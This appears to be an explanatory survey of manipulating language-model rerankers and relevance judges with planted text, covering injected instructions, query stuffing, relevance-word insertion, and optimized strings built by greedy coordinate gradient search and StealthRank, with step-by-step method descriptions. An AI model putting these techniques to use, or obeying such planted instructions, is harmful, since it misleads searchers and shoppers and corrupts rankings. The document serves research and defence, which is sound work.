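# Manipulating Language-Model Rerankers with Text Planted in Documents

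## How a language-model reranker works and where planted text enters

A language-model reranker is a large language model that orders a short list of documents by relevance to a search query. Researchers took up the method in 2023, when *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues) showed that GPT-4, given only a written prompt, could reorder search results better than models trained specially for the job. Deployed search systems have increasingly adopted it since. The model ranks a page by its text, which the page's owner chooses. Planted text is any wording that someone puts into a document to change how a model ranks or uses it.

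The incentive to plant text in documents has grown with answer engines, search products such as Perplexity or Google's AI Mode that answer in written text and cite a few sources. Readers may never see a page that the model ranks low. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Amazon's report that shoppers who talk to its assistant Rufus are over 60% more likely to complete a purchase. These shoppers may have been closer to buying anyway, but sellers will still notice the figure.

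### One query through the pipeline

An imaginary online shoe shop has 40,000 product pages, each written by a seller. A shopper searches for "waterproof boots for wide feet". This example uses four of the pages. The Tarn is a waterproof boot in wide fittings. The Fell is also waterproof but is roomy only in its largest sizes. The Moss is a wide shoe that keeps out light rain. The Dune is an open summer sandal, but its seller wants the shop to recommend it anyway.

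The retriever runs first and must be fast because it considers all 40,000 pages. One common retriever, BM25, scores a page by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight. A dense retriever turns the query and every page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Either retriever keeps, say, ten pages. The Dune ranks tenth because its description advertises relief from "waterproof boots" and mentions "wide feet".

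The reranker then reads those ten more closely and reorders them. The top five go to the generator, the language model that writes an answer recommending three products. Yin and colleagues used these numbers in their test on Amazon listings; academic tests of rerankers more often start from a hundred passages.

So the Dune's seller has to get past three stages, and an edit aimed at one of them changes the text that the others see. Many published experiments avoid this difficulty by using a frozen-context test, in which the researcher puts the attacked document straight into the candidate list or the generator's input. In an end-to-end test, the system indexes the edited page again and the page must pass retrieval and reranking on its own, where many attacks fail. The seller can also see only part of this process. Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*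 that publishers generally see neither the full list of retrieved pages nor the reranker's scores, and that an engine may decide not to search at all.

### Four ways to ask a model for a ranking

A language model produces text, so someone has to turn text into an order. Four schemes are in use.

| Scheme | One prompt holds | The model returns | Calls to rank N documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | the query and one document | yes or no, with a probability | N |
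| Pairwise | the query and two documents | the label of the better one | N² − N for all pairs, or on the order of k·log₂N with sorting |
| Listwise | the query and a numbered list | the whole order | about N/s per pass |
| Setwise | the query and three or more documents | the label of the best one | on the order of k·log_cN with sorting |

Here k is the number of top-ranked documents wanted, s is how many positions a listwise window moves at each step, and c is the number of documents a setwise prompt compares at once.

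Pointwise ranking scores each page alone. In the usual version, the model says whether the passage answers the query, and the score is 1 + p(Yes) if it says yes and 1 − p(No) if it says no. For example, the Tarn scores 1.9 if the model says yes with probability 0.9, and the Dune scores 0.2 if it says no with probability 0.8. Another version uses the probability the model assigns to the shopper's query as a question about the page. Both versions need the model's output probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't provide, and those probabilities must mean the same thing from one page to the next. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* that ranking doesn't require comparable probabilities, since only the relative order matters.

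Qin and colleagues' pairwise prompt therefore shows the model two passages and asks for the label of the more relevant one. Models can favour whichever passage comes first, so they ran every pair twice with the order swapped. A passage earned a point for each passage it beat both times and half a point for each pair where the two answers conflicted. Ranking ten passages this way takes 90 calls and ranking a hundred takes 9,900, so practical versions use a sorting algorithm and compare only the pairs they need.

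A listwise prompt contains many numbered passages, and the model lists their numbers in order of relevance. Sun and colleagues could not fit a hundred passages into one prompt, so they used a window of twenty that started at the bottom of the list and moved up ten places at a time. A passage at the very bottom can reach the top in a single pass if the model ranks it in the top ten of every window on the way. Listwise output can also contain errors that a yes-or-no answer cannot, such as missing passages. Over 97 queries, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT left out passages 153 times, while GPT-4 did so once.

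*A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking* (Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) proposed setwise ranking, in which the model picks the best page from a small set and a sorting algorithm uses each answer to decide which pages to compare next. In the paper's comparison, pairwise prompting ranked pages best but was the least efficient, pointwise prompting was efficient but ranked them less well, and setwise prompting kept most of the pairwise quality with far fewer model calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Janićijević and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that trade-off and refined the method by putting the page that already ranks higher in position A and having the model answer A whenever it finds no clear difference. Together with a new sorting routine, this cut query time by 31%.

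### One stream of text

Each scheme uses a template, a text with gaps. The pairwise template has a question containing the query, then one product page labeled "Passage A:", the other labeled "Passage B:", and finally a request to output one of the two labels. A program fills the gaps and gives the model a single string. The model breaks the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next from all of them. No separate field records that some tokens came from the shop and others from a sandal seller. The parts are separated by labels, line breaks and bracketed numbers, and a seller can type all of those too.

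Chat formats mark each turn of a conversation with a role, but the chat version of the listwise prompt puts both the passages and the final request to rank in user turns. The role markers therefore don't distinguish the seller's text from the operator's instructions.

The scheme also determines what planted text can affect. In a pointwise prompt, text on the Dune's page can affect only the Dune's score. In the other three, the Dune shares the prompt with its rivals, so its text can affect how the model compares them.

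Honest edits reach the reranker the same way planted text does. If the Dune did come in wide fittings, its seller would help shoppers by saying so. Martinez, who reviewed 45 studies, proposes distinguishing optimization from manipulation by truthfulness, preserved meaning, disclosure and the absence of hidden instructions, because both aim for visibility.

### Three kinds of planted text and what each requires

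An injected instruction directs the model to prefer the page that contains it. It may replace the task, for example by naming the page as the required answer, or redefine relevance so that the page qualifies. A seller needs no access to the model or its replies, because the passage added to the product description is fixed.

An optimized string is produced by an algorithm that searches for tokens that raise the document's rank. The usual algorithm computes gradients, which measure how the model's output would shift if each token changed, then swaps tokens and repeats. Yin and colleagues ran three such attacks, which took 600 to 2,000 steps to produce strings of about thirty tokens. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so this is a white-box attack. A seller who lacks the weights can optimize against a substitute model and hope that the string also works on the target reranker.

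Persuasive rewriting rewords the page in ordinary prose, with claims, quotations or reasons to buy. Anyone can do this by hand, but stronger versions use a second language model to revise the text based on what the target system recommends. This is a black-box attack, meaning it needs at most the target's outputs. Two of the attacks that Yin and colleagues tested repeat the revision for up to five rounds. The same process can improve an injected instruction, so the kinds of attack overlap in practice.

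Black-box attackers can have different amounts of access. In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) distinguish score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees each document's relevance score, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the order of results. A real search engine normally shows only the order. The attacker also has to know roughly what people will search for. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) assume an attacker who adds a single passage to the collection, and note that the key terms of a query are enough when its exact wording is unknown.

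All of this concerns a page's place in the ranking. A separate line of research covers poisoning, where an attacker plants passages with false answers in a collection so that the generator repeats them.

### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate is the share of valid trials in which the attacked document reaches the attacker's goal, usually first place. Valid trials exclude those in which the model returned something unusable, which sometimes leaves few. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an earlier paper from the Queensland group behind *Can It Reach the Generator?*, repeated another team's experiments. In one listwise test of Gemma-3-27B, the original rate of 95% came from 256 valid outputs. The repeat, with a corrected prompt, produced 3,815 valid outputs and a rate of 93%. The figure held up, but the first run alone could not have shown that it would.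 Papers also define the goal differently. Wu and colleagues count any rise as a success, even from place 60 to 59, while Tamber and Lin report separately how often a passage comes first and how often it enters the top five.

Success rates describe the attacker's gain. For the searcher's loss, researchers use nDCG@10, the normalized discounted cumulative gain of the top ten results, which runs from 0 to 1. Human assessors first grade each document. Each grade is then divided by a discount that grows with the document's place, and the results are added up:

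$$\mathrm{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $g_i$ is the grade of the document in place $i$. Dividing by the same sum for the best possible order gives nDCG@10.

Suppose the assessors grade the Tarn 3, the Fell 2, the Moss 1 and the Dune 0, and these four make up the whole list. The reranker first puts them in the ideal order. Then planted text lifts the Dune to first place and moves the others down one place each.

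| Place | Before | Contribution | After | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tarn (3) | 3.00 | Dune (0) | 0.00 |
| 2 | Fell (2) | 1.26 | Tarn (3) | 1.89 |
| 3 | Moss (1) | 0.50 | Fell (2) | 1.00 |
| 4 | Dune (0) | 0.00 | Moss (1) | 0.43 |
| Sum | | 4.76 | | 3.32 |

The nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 3.32/4.76, or 0.70. Had the Moss's seller done the same, it would have fallen only to 0.82, because the Moss is at least somewhat relevant. The attack success rate is 100% in both cases. The size of the drop also depends on the grades. In the Amazon data that Yin and colleagues used, an exact match has a gain of 1, a substitute 0.1, a complement 0.01 and an irrelevant product 0, and on that scale the Dune's rise would lower nDCG@10 to 0.64. The value fell much further in the Queensland group's reranking tests than it would with a single seller, because the researchers planted text in every irrelevant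 candidate at once.

### Keyword stuffing and word substitution

Web publishers manipulated search rankings long before language models were used as rerankers. Early search engines relied heavily on matching words, so spammers repeated popular search terms in a page's body, title and meta tags, which are descriptive fields that browsers do not display. Some made the words the same colour as the background so that crawlers would read them but visitors would not see them. Search engines responded with spam filters, which look for unnatural repetition, among other signs.

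Around 2020 researchers began to probe neural rankers, mainly models built on BERT, a 2018 language model that developers fine-tuned to score a passage's relevance to a query. In *One word at a time* (2020), Raval and Verma found that changing one to three tokens could lower a document by several places. In *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022), Wang, Lyu and Anand added up to five tokens to the start of documents and saw large shifts both up and down. On long web pages, a single token was enough to move a page 46 places. Tokens at the start of a document had the most effect.

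*PRADA* turned this fragility into a practical way to promote documents. The attacker, who sees only the order of results, sends many queries to the target ranker, treats the top result of each as relevant, and trains a substitute BERT model on those judgements. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to find the words in a document that most influence its rank. These words are replaced with near-synonyms one at a time, and a replacement is kept only if the target ranker moves the document up.

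Wu and colleagues tested PRADA on 200 queries, with nine documents per query taken from ranks 11 to 100. It raised the rank of 96.7% of long documents while changing 4% of their words. Simply repeating query terms did almost as well on long documents (93.1%) and better on short passages (99.5%, against 91.4% for PRADA). But repetition was easier to detect. A spam detector at its least strict setting caught 81% of the documents with repeated terms and 7.1% of PRADA's. Human judges thought 85% of PRADA's documents were unaltered, close to the 88% for real originals, but only 6% of those with repeated terms.

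*One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) has since cut the edit to a single word, the one closest in meaning to the query as a whole. When access to the ranker's gradients was used to choose where to insert the word, it raised 91% of documents on a BERT ranker, by 13 places on average. PRADA, given the same access, raised 97% by 18 places but changed about 12% of the words. Placing the word at the front of the document, which requires no such access, still worked 57% of the time.

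Those percentages count any upward move. The documents most vulnerable to the one-word attack ranked between 40th and 80th, and gaining 13 places from there leaves a page far outside a generator's top five. Karmakar and colleagues reply that search systems shorten their candidate lists sharply between stages, so a move in the middle of the list can decide whether a page is kept. That is a fair point when the cutoff falls in the middle, but it doesn't apply to the Dune, which has to move from tenth place into the top five.

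A BERT ranker takes a query and a passage and outputs a number. Its input contains no instruction that an attacker could imitate or override, so attackers could only make their text look more relevant. An exception was monoT5, a trained scorer whose input frames each passage with fixed words such as "Relevant". Attackers found that they could use those words in their own text.

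## Relevance words and off-topic sentences in passages scored one at a time

monoT5 is a reranker from 2020 built on T5, a Google language model that reads one text and writes another. Its input consists of the query after the label "Query", the passage after the label "Document", and finally the label "Relevant", which the model has to complete. In training, its developers supplied "true" as the completion for relevant passages and "false" for the rest. To rank a passage, monoT5 computes a raw score z for each of those two words and converts the pair into a probability:

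$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}} + e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

That probability, s, is the passage's relevance score. The model computes it by predicting the next word from all the text before it, including whatever the page's owner wrote. Language models tend to repeat words that have just occurred and to continue a text without contradicting it. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, worked out how a page could exploit both tendencies.

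In one example, the search is for how long fleas live. The passage is a two-sentence advert for flea remedies, and its only information is that fleas live a long time. monoT5 scores it 0.11. The score rises to 0.25 when the advert opens with the prompt's own label followed by "true", and to 0.46 when it opens with "true" repeated. A subtler version, which uses "true" and "relevant" as ordinary adjectives in the advert, scores 0.33.

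At 0.46 the model still rates "false" as more likely. But a reranker only sorts by score, so the advert now ranks above every passage that scored between 0.11 and 0.46. The attacker has to know the wording of the prompt but doesn't need the model's weights or the query. Unlike PRADA and the one-word attack, which tailor a page to one query, this edit works on any search that brings the page up.

### Which words worked on which model

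Parry and colleagues tested the idea on the 2019 and 2020 queries of the TREC Deep Learning track, a public evaluation in which human assessors grade passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of 8.8 million web passages. For each query, they took the top 1,000 BM25 results, altered one passage at a time and counted how many places it moved when monoT5 reordered the list. They planted each word one to five times, at the start, at the end or at a random point. The table gives the average number of places gained on the 2019 queries, using the position and number of repetitions that worked best for each word.

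| Planted word | monoT5-small | monoT5-base | monoT5-large | monoT5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "relevant" (from the prompt) | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
| "information" (a control) | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| "important" (a near-synonym) | −1.7 | −5.2 | +0.8 | +42.3 |

The gain of 64 places came from putting "relevant" five times at the start of the passage, which moved 78% of passages up on monoT5-base. The same word slightly hurt passages on the 3-billion-parameter model, but that model was vulnerable to "important", which lifted passages 42 places, and 50 places on the 2020 queries.

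The control results don't fit the theory well. Parry and colleagues chose "information" as a neutral substitute for "relevant", but it worked nearly as well as "relevant" on monoT5-base and far better on monoT5-small. Both words were followed by a colon, like the field labels in the prompt, so monoT5 may treat any word with a colon at the start of a passage as another field of its template. The control words had little effect on rerankers outside the T5 family, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

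Inserted words generally raised a passage's monoT5 score when placed at the start of the passage and lowered it when placed at the end. The pattern was reversed for Electra, a BERT-style reranker whose input has none of monoT5's template labels. Adding "important" or "significant" to the end of a passage raised it 26 and 27 places on Electra, respectively. Relevance vocabulary can therefore raise a score even when there is no template to imitate.

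An average over 1,000 results also hides differences by rank. Passages near the top moved much less, in either direction, than passages ranked between 500 and 700, and a page that climbs from 600th to 536th gains no readers. The harm to searchers was therefore modest. When every non-relevant passage carried its most effective injection, monoT5's nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries fell from 0.70 to 0.67.

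A filter could easily catch a word repeated five times, so Parry and colleagues also had ChatGPT and the small open model Alpaca edit the passages. One kind of edit paraphrased the passage to include the relevance words, and the other added a one-sentence summary containing them to the front. The ChatGPT edits cost less than five euros in total. On monoT5-base they gained only two or three places, measured over the top 100 results rather than the full thousand, and about half of the passages moved up. On the 3B model they made no significant difference.

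The planted words didn't raise passages in BM25's ranking, because BM25 counts only query words and searchers rarely type "true" or "relevant". BM25 also scores longer documents lower, so adding a single word lowered a passage by about 22 places on average. Prepended summaries were the exception, raising passages three or four places with Alpaca, because a summary repeats the passage's own useful terms. The test began with passages that BM25 had already retrieved, so it didn't measure how many passages with planted words BM25 would have ranked too low to reach monoT5. Planted words can raise a passage's BM25 rank if they come from the query.

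### Stuffed queries and stray sentences

An attacker can try to promote irrelevant text by adding the query's words to it or by hiding it inside a passage that deserves a high rank. Tamber and Lin tried both on four pointwise rerankers: monoT5-base, monoT5-large, RankT5 (also a T5 model), and MiniLM, a small BERT-style model. In a frozen-context test, they ranked each planted passage against the top 100 BM25 results for the TREC queries.

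In the stuffing test, Tamber and Lin put the query at the start of random MS MARCO passages. With one copy of the query, monoT5-base ranked the random passage first 8% of the time and in the top five 27% of the time. Three copies raised these figures to 29% and 61%. Adding only the query's keywords worked less well, and adding anything at the end of the passage hardly worked. On the T5 rerankers, meaningless text did better than real text. A string of randomly chosen words with the query repeated three times reached monoT5-large's top five 73% of the time. Tamber and Lin suggest that such text has no coherent context of its own to compete with the planted query, though they aren't sure.

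The effect of planting the query in a passage depends heavily on the kind of query. On SciFact and Climate-FEVER, where each query is a factual claim to check, a random passage containing the query ranked first on monoT5-large in 85% and 99% of trials. On the 2019 TREC queries, which are mostly short questions, it did so in 4%. A high score is less of a mistake when the query is a claim, because planting it adds an on-topic sentence to the passage, whereas planting a question doesn't supply an answer.

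Stuffing also helped passages that already ranked near the top far more than those ranked far below. When Tamber and Lin put the query in front of the passage that monoT5-large had ranked fifth, it rose to first place 71% of the time. In the shoe shop, the seller of the Fell, which is roomy only in its largest sizes, would gain much more from this trick than the seller of the Dune.

For the second approach, they took the passage that each reranker scored highest and inserted one random sentence from elsewhere in MS MARCO. The altered copy had to compete with the original, so it seldom came first. When the sentence was at the end, the copy still reached the top five in 88% to 97% of trials, depending on the reranker. Sentences from a collection of hateful text did at least as well as random ones of similar length. An advertiser could therefore copy a good article, add a line of advertising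 at the end and expect the copy to rank almost as high as the original.

### Model judges and the two grading experiments

Researchers also use language models as relevance judges, which grade passages from 0 to 3 in place of human assessors. This makes it much cheaper to build the test collections needed to compute nDCG@10. A relevance judge reads one passage at a time, like a pointwise reranker, so the same attacks apply.

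Stuffing queries into passages had little effect on Tamber and Lin's two judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o gave a top grade to at most 0.2% of random or scrambled passages containing the query, regardless of how many copies they contained. Llama-3.1-8B had one odd failure, giving a 2 or 3 to 22% of scrambled passages with the query's keywords at the end.

Unrelated sentences had a very different effect. When one opened a relevant passage, GPT-4o gave 53% of the passages a score of 3 and 98% a score of at least 2. Only 31% scored 3 when the sentence came last, whereas the rerankers were more lenient when it came last. Two unrelated sentences raised the share of 3s to 56%. GPT-4o penalised hateful sentences somewhat, giving 41% of those passages a score of 3, compared with 63% for random sentences of matching length.

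The severity of this problem depends on the grading scale. A 3 requires a passage dedicated to the query that contains the exact answer, while a 2 allows an answer hidden among extraneous information. A passage with a good answer and one irrelevant sentence closely fits the description of a 2. The 98% figure therefore comes mostly from correct grading, and the 53% is the real error. That error is still substantial, because MS MARCO passages average three and a half sentences and the irrelevant sentence makes up about a fifth of the text. Tamber and Lin also trained classifiers to detect such passages, with uneven results on unfamiliar topics.

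The finding on stuffed queries seems to contradict *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI with three prompts on queries from 2021 and 2022. Passages that a model wrongly labelled relevant tended to contain more of the query's words. For GPT-4, these passages contained 80% of the query words on average, against 69% for passages it correctly rejected. Alaofi and colleagues then planted the query in passages of random words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant.

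The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. The 26% figure is for GPT-4, an older model, and GPT-4o resisted random-word passages in Alaofi and colleagues' tests too. The prompt doesn't explain the disagreement, since Tamber and Lin reused that same simple prompt.

The rest of the difference comes from the passages and the measure. Alaofi and colleagues also planted queries in passages that search systems had retrieved but both human assessors and the model had graded 0. These passages were usually close to the topic, and they fooled every model more often than random words did, though usually only into a grade of 1. Alaofi and colleagues reported the average error, which counts a 1 as a mistake. Tamber and Lin counted only grades of 2 and 3, so such small increases would not appear in their results.

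Tamber and Lin's appendix supports this reading. When they put the query in front of passages that GPT-4o had graded 2, GPT-4o raised 46% of them to 3 and lowered about 6%. It resists a stuffed query when the rest of the passage is irrelevant, but much less when the passage already comes close to answering the query.

In Alaofi and colleagues' tests, models given the simple prompt agreed well with human grades but were substantially easier to manipulate than models given the longer prompts. A developer who picked a judge by its overall agreement score could easily choose one that is vulnerable to manipulation.

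### Whether the models count signals or follow the text

One explanation for these results is that the model accepts planted statements that the passage is relevant. Another is that it adds up features that usually accompany relevance, such as the query's words, whether or not the passage answers the query.

Parry and colleagues' results suggest that monoT5 counts relevance words rather than treating them as a verdict. On the 2019 data, adding the prompt's label followed by "false" moved passages up 47 places with monoT5-base, compared with 31 for the same label followed by "true". If the model had treated the planted text as a verdict, "false" would have moved passages down. Repeating "irrelevant" five times also moved passages up 30 places, probably in part because the tokenizer can split the word into fragments that include "relevant".

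In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of whether the model counts query words. They took passages that both human assessors and the model had graded 0 and added one of three kinds of sentence at the start. For a query asking whether goldfish grow, the first kind answered the question without using any of its words, by saying that orange cyprinids keep increasing in size. The second used "goldfish" and "grow" in a sentence about word grouping that didn't answer the question. The third repeated the query.

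The judges were four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They usually gave passages containing the real answer a 1 or 2, and rarely a 3. Passages containing the bare query often got a 3, and Gemma-3-4B gave most of them that grade. Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were harder to mislead, and Qwen mostly gave passages with the word-grouping sentence a 0. The low grades for the real answer are easier to defend, since a single oddly worded sentence in front of an off-topic passage might well deserve a 2, but a 3 for the bare query is indefensible because the query contains no information.

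The models' confidence did not help identify wrong grades either. On the 2019 queries, Qwen assigned an average probability of 0.976 to its grade when it wrongly called a passage relevant and 0.977 when it was right. Shortening a passage while keeping its meaning lowered its grade, and padding a poor passage tended to raise its grade.

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, dispute that words shared with the query strongly drive false positives. They had Llama-3.1-8B score Wikipedia articles that human assessors had judged non-relevant. The correlation between the model's relevance probability and the article's BM25 score was only 0.26 on one set of queries and 0.28 on another.

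But those articles contained no planted text. They also came from the top 100 of a merged ranking from many search systems, so most of them probably shared many words with the query, which makes a correlation with word overlap harder to detect. The model called about 70% of them relevant, so much of its error came from calling too many articles relevant. An exact copy of the query can still work as an attack even if word overlap explains little of a model's ordinary error.

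*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, July 2026) compared planted queries with planted instructions in eight languages. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, graded English passages for the 2022 TREC queries. The table shows false-positive rates for five of the languages. A false positive is a case where the model rated a passage as more relevant than the human assessors did.

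| Language of planted text | GPT-OSS, query | GPT-OSS, instruction | Qwen3, query | Qwen3, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 22% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| English | 27% | 69% | 38% | 54% |
| Russian | 30% | 38% | 35% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 31% | 28% | 36% | 54% |
| Thai | 30% | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| Swahili | 26% | 18% | 30% | 35% |

The planted query had a small effect that barely depended on its language. A Thai translation shares no words with an English query, so the models can't simply have been matching words. They seem to respond to any sign that the passage is about the query's subject. Some of these rises are small enough that the choice of baseline matters. The paper's text gives lower baselines of 19% and 23%, which would make the rises slightly larger.

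Planted instructions tripled GPT-OSS's false positives in English but had no effect in Thai or Swahili, perhaps because the model follows instructions less reliably in those languages. Qwen3 was vulnerable to them in every language tested. These results are evidence that models sometimes obey planted text.

Alaofi and colleagues had found instructions weaker than stuffed queries, but their "instruction" was an assertion that repeated the definition of a score of 3 as if describing the passage. Every large model except Command-R+ still gave a score of 0 to random words containing that sentence. Vo and colleagues took their instructions from a contest whose entrants tried to manipulate model judges, and planted them in real passages that search systems had retrieved. The two experiments also used different models, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results came from the wording.

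Vo and colleagues also tried a filter that uses a language model to find and delete injected text before grading. It cut GPT-OSS's false positives on English instructions from 69% to 25%. The filter generally didn't remove planted queries until the researchers instructed it to look for them, and some reworded queries still got past. A repeated question doesn't look like an attack because many legitimate help pages open with the question they answer. With the filter in place, irrelevant text written to resemble a natural passage on the topic still produced a 35% false-positive rate on Qwen3 in English.

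Neither explanation covers Tamber and Lin's off-topic sentences, which contain no query words and no instruction. The model gives nearly full credit for the relevant part of a passage and takes little off for the rest. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that training a reranker to withstand word swaps did not protect it well against injected sentences and queries, so a reranker probably needs direct training on those injections.

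A type of model that resists injected instructions can still be swayed by repeated words. Yin and colleagues found that encoder-decoder rerankers, the design monoT5 uses, strongly resist injected instructions. They did not test pointwise ranking, but their result came from other models in the T5 family, the family in which a repeated word moved a passage up 64 places.

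## Optimized strings on product pages

Parry and colleagues chose their planted words by working out which ones monoT5's prompt would lead the model to repeat. With an optimized string, an algorithm chooses the text, and the attacker may never know why it works. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) tried this on a shopping assistant in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*.

Kumar and Lakkaraju invented a catalogue of ten coffee machines, each with a name, description, price, capacity, customer rating and a note on the kind of buyer it suits. The recommender was Llama-2, an open-weight model Meta released in 2023. Its prompt contained an instruction to return a numbered list of recommendations, then all ten entries, then a shopper's request for an affordable coffee machine. The researchers added their string, which they call a strategic text sequence, to one field of one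 entry. They used no retriever, so this was a frozen-context test.

They promoted two machines, one at a time, and ran the recommender 200 times with and without each string.

| Target | Price | Usual place without the string | Place with the string | Search rounds to reach first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColdBrew Master | $199 | not recommended | first in most runs | about 100 |
| QuickBrew Express | $89 | second, never first | often first | up to 1,000 |

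The ColdBrew Master is a poor match for the shopper's request, since the catalogue also has machines at $29 and $59. In one answer, Llama-2 listed it first, gave its price correctly and called it relatively inexpensive. The same answer put a $349 machine third, so Llama-2 judged affordability badly even for a product with no planted text, though the string in its prompt may have contributed. A model that judges affordability this badly is probably easier to manipulate than a current one.

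### The objective

A product's rank is awkward to optimize directly. It comes from a finished list, so most small changes to the string leave it exactly where it was and give the search nothing to follow. Kumar and Lakkaraju therefore optimized something smoother, the probability that the answer opens with "1." and the target's name. If that opening consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, and $x(s)$ is the whole prompt with the string $s$ in place, the search looks for the $s$ that minimizes

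$$L(s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P\big(t_j \mid x(s), t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}\big)$$

The sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole opening, so a lower loss means a more probable opening. Suppose the shoe shop's model starts with "1." with probability 0.9 and then writes "Dune" with probability 0.01. The opening has a probability of 0.009 and a loss of 4.7. A string that raises the probability of "Dune" to 0.6 cuts the loss to 0.6.

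The loss is only a proxy for what the seller wants. In the answer described above, Llama-2 began with a pleasantry instead of "1.", but it still listed the ColdBrew Master first. The same objective also has benign uses. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) uses it to optimize a string that makes a model start its review of a paper with a chosen phrase, which marks the review as machine-written.

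### The greedy coordinate gradient search

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a string of 20 tokens has 640,000 possible one-token changes, and testing each would take a separate run of the model. Kumar and Lakkaraju used greedy coordinate gradient search, a method from 2023 for getting past chatbots' safety training, which avoids most of those runs. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), a paper on gibberish prompts, sets out the steps:

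1. Fill the string with placeholder tokens, such as asterisks.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each position in the string. This gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token stood there.
3. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens with the largest estimated drop in loss.
4. Make a batch of copies of the string. In each copy, replace one token with a random choice from the shortlist for its position.
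5. Run the model on every copy, compute the exact loss and keep the copy with the lowest. Go back to step 2.

*Talking Nonsense* used 20 tokens, a *k* of 256, batches of 256 and 1,000 rounds. In each round, the gradient narrows 640,000 possible changes to 5,120, and the search tests 256 of those. The exact check in step 5 matters because a gradient describes very small changes, but swapping a whole token is a large one, so the estimates are often wrong. Only step 2 needs the model's weights.

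In the results above, the ten products always appeared in the same order. A real engine's order would vary, so Kumar and Lakkaraju did another 200 runs, shuffling the catalogue before each one. The string for the ColdBrew Master raised that product's rank in about 40% of these runs and made no difference in nearly all the others. The string for the QuickBrew Express lowered that product's rank about as often as it raised it.

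They then moved the shuffling into the search, drawing a new random product order in every round. With a fixed order, the search can settle on tokens that work only because of a detail of that prompt, such as which product comes just before the string or how far the string is from the shopper's question. With a new order each round, such tokens soon stop lowering the loss and the search replaces them, so the tokens that last are those that help in most orders. For both machines, the new strings helped much more often and rarely did harm.

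The experiment varied only the order of the products. The instruction, the shopper's question and the nine rival entries stayed the same, so the experiment couldn't show whether a string would still work if any of them changed.

### Why the strings are gibberish

The search selects tokens only by their effect on the loss. Very few sequences of 20 or 30 tokens are readable English, and the objective doesn't favour them, so the result is a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation, markup and pieces of other languages. A shopper reading the ColdBrew Master's entry would notice it at once.

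A program can notice it too, by measuring text perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, this is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used the open model Vicuna-7B to measure the perplexity of strings from greedy coordinate gradient search. The averages ranged from about 1,700 to 196,000, depending on the dataset and the model under attack. Guessing blindly among Vicuna's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000 on any text, so the highest averages were worse than blind guessing. A few extreme strings can inflate such an average, but ordinary product descriptions score far lower, and a simple perplexity filter catches the strings.

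### StealthRank: searching for a string that reads like a description

Tang and colleagues tried to make the string readable by adding readability to the objective. Their method, StealthRank, minimizes a total that they call energy, a term from physics, where systems tend to settle into low-energy states:

$$E = 50\,E_{\text{rank}} + E_{\text{fluency}} + 5\,E_{\text{words}}$$

$E_{\text{rank}}$ is essentially Kumar and Lakkaraju's loss. $E_{\text{fluency}}$ is high when the language model assigns low probability to the string's tokens. $E_{\text{words}}$ penalizes a list of promotional terms, such as "top choice" and "must recommend", which a keyword filter would catch. Tang and colleagues picked the weights by trying many combinations.

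StealthRank also searches differently. Instead of swapping tokens, it keeps a table with a score for every vocabulary token at each of the string's 30 positions. These scores can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient directly. It uses Langevin dynamics, which moves the table $\tilde{y}$ a small step downhill and adds random noise:

$$\tilde{y}^{(n+1)} = \tilde{y}^{(n)} - \eta\,\nabla E\big(\tilde{y}^{(n)}\big) + \epsilon^{(n)}$$

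Here $\eta$ is the step size, 0.03, and $\epsilon^{(n)}$ is the noise, which shrinks over 2,000 steps to help the search leave poor regions early on and settle later. The search starts from text that the model wrote when asked to help promote the product. The final string consists of the highest-scoring token at each position.

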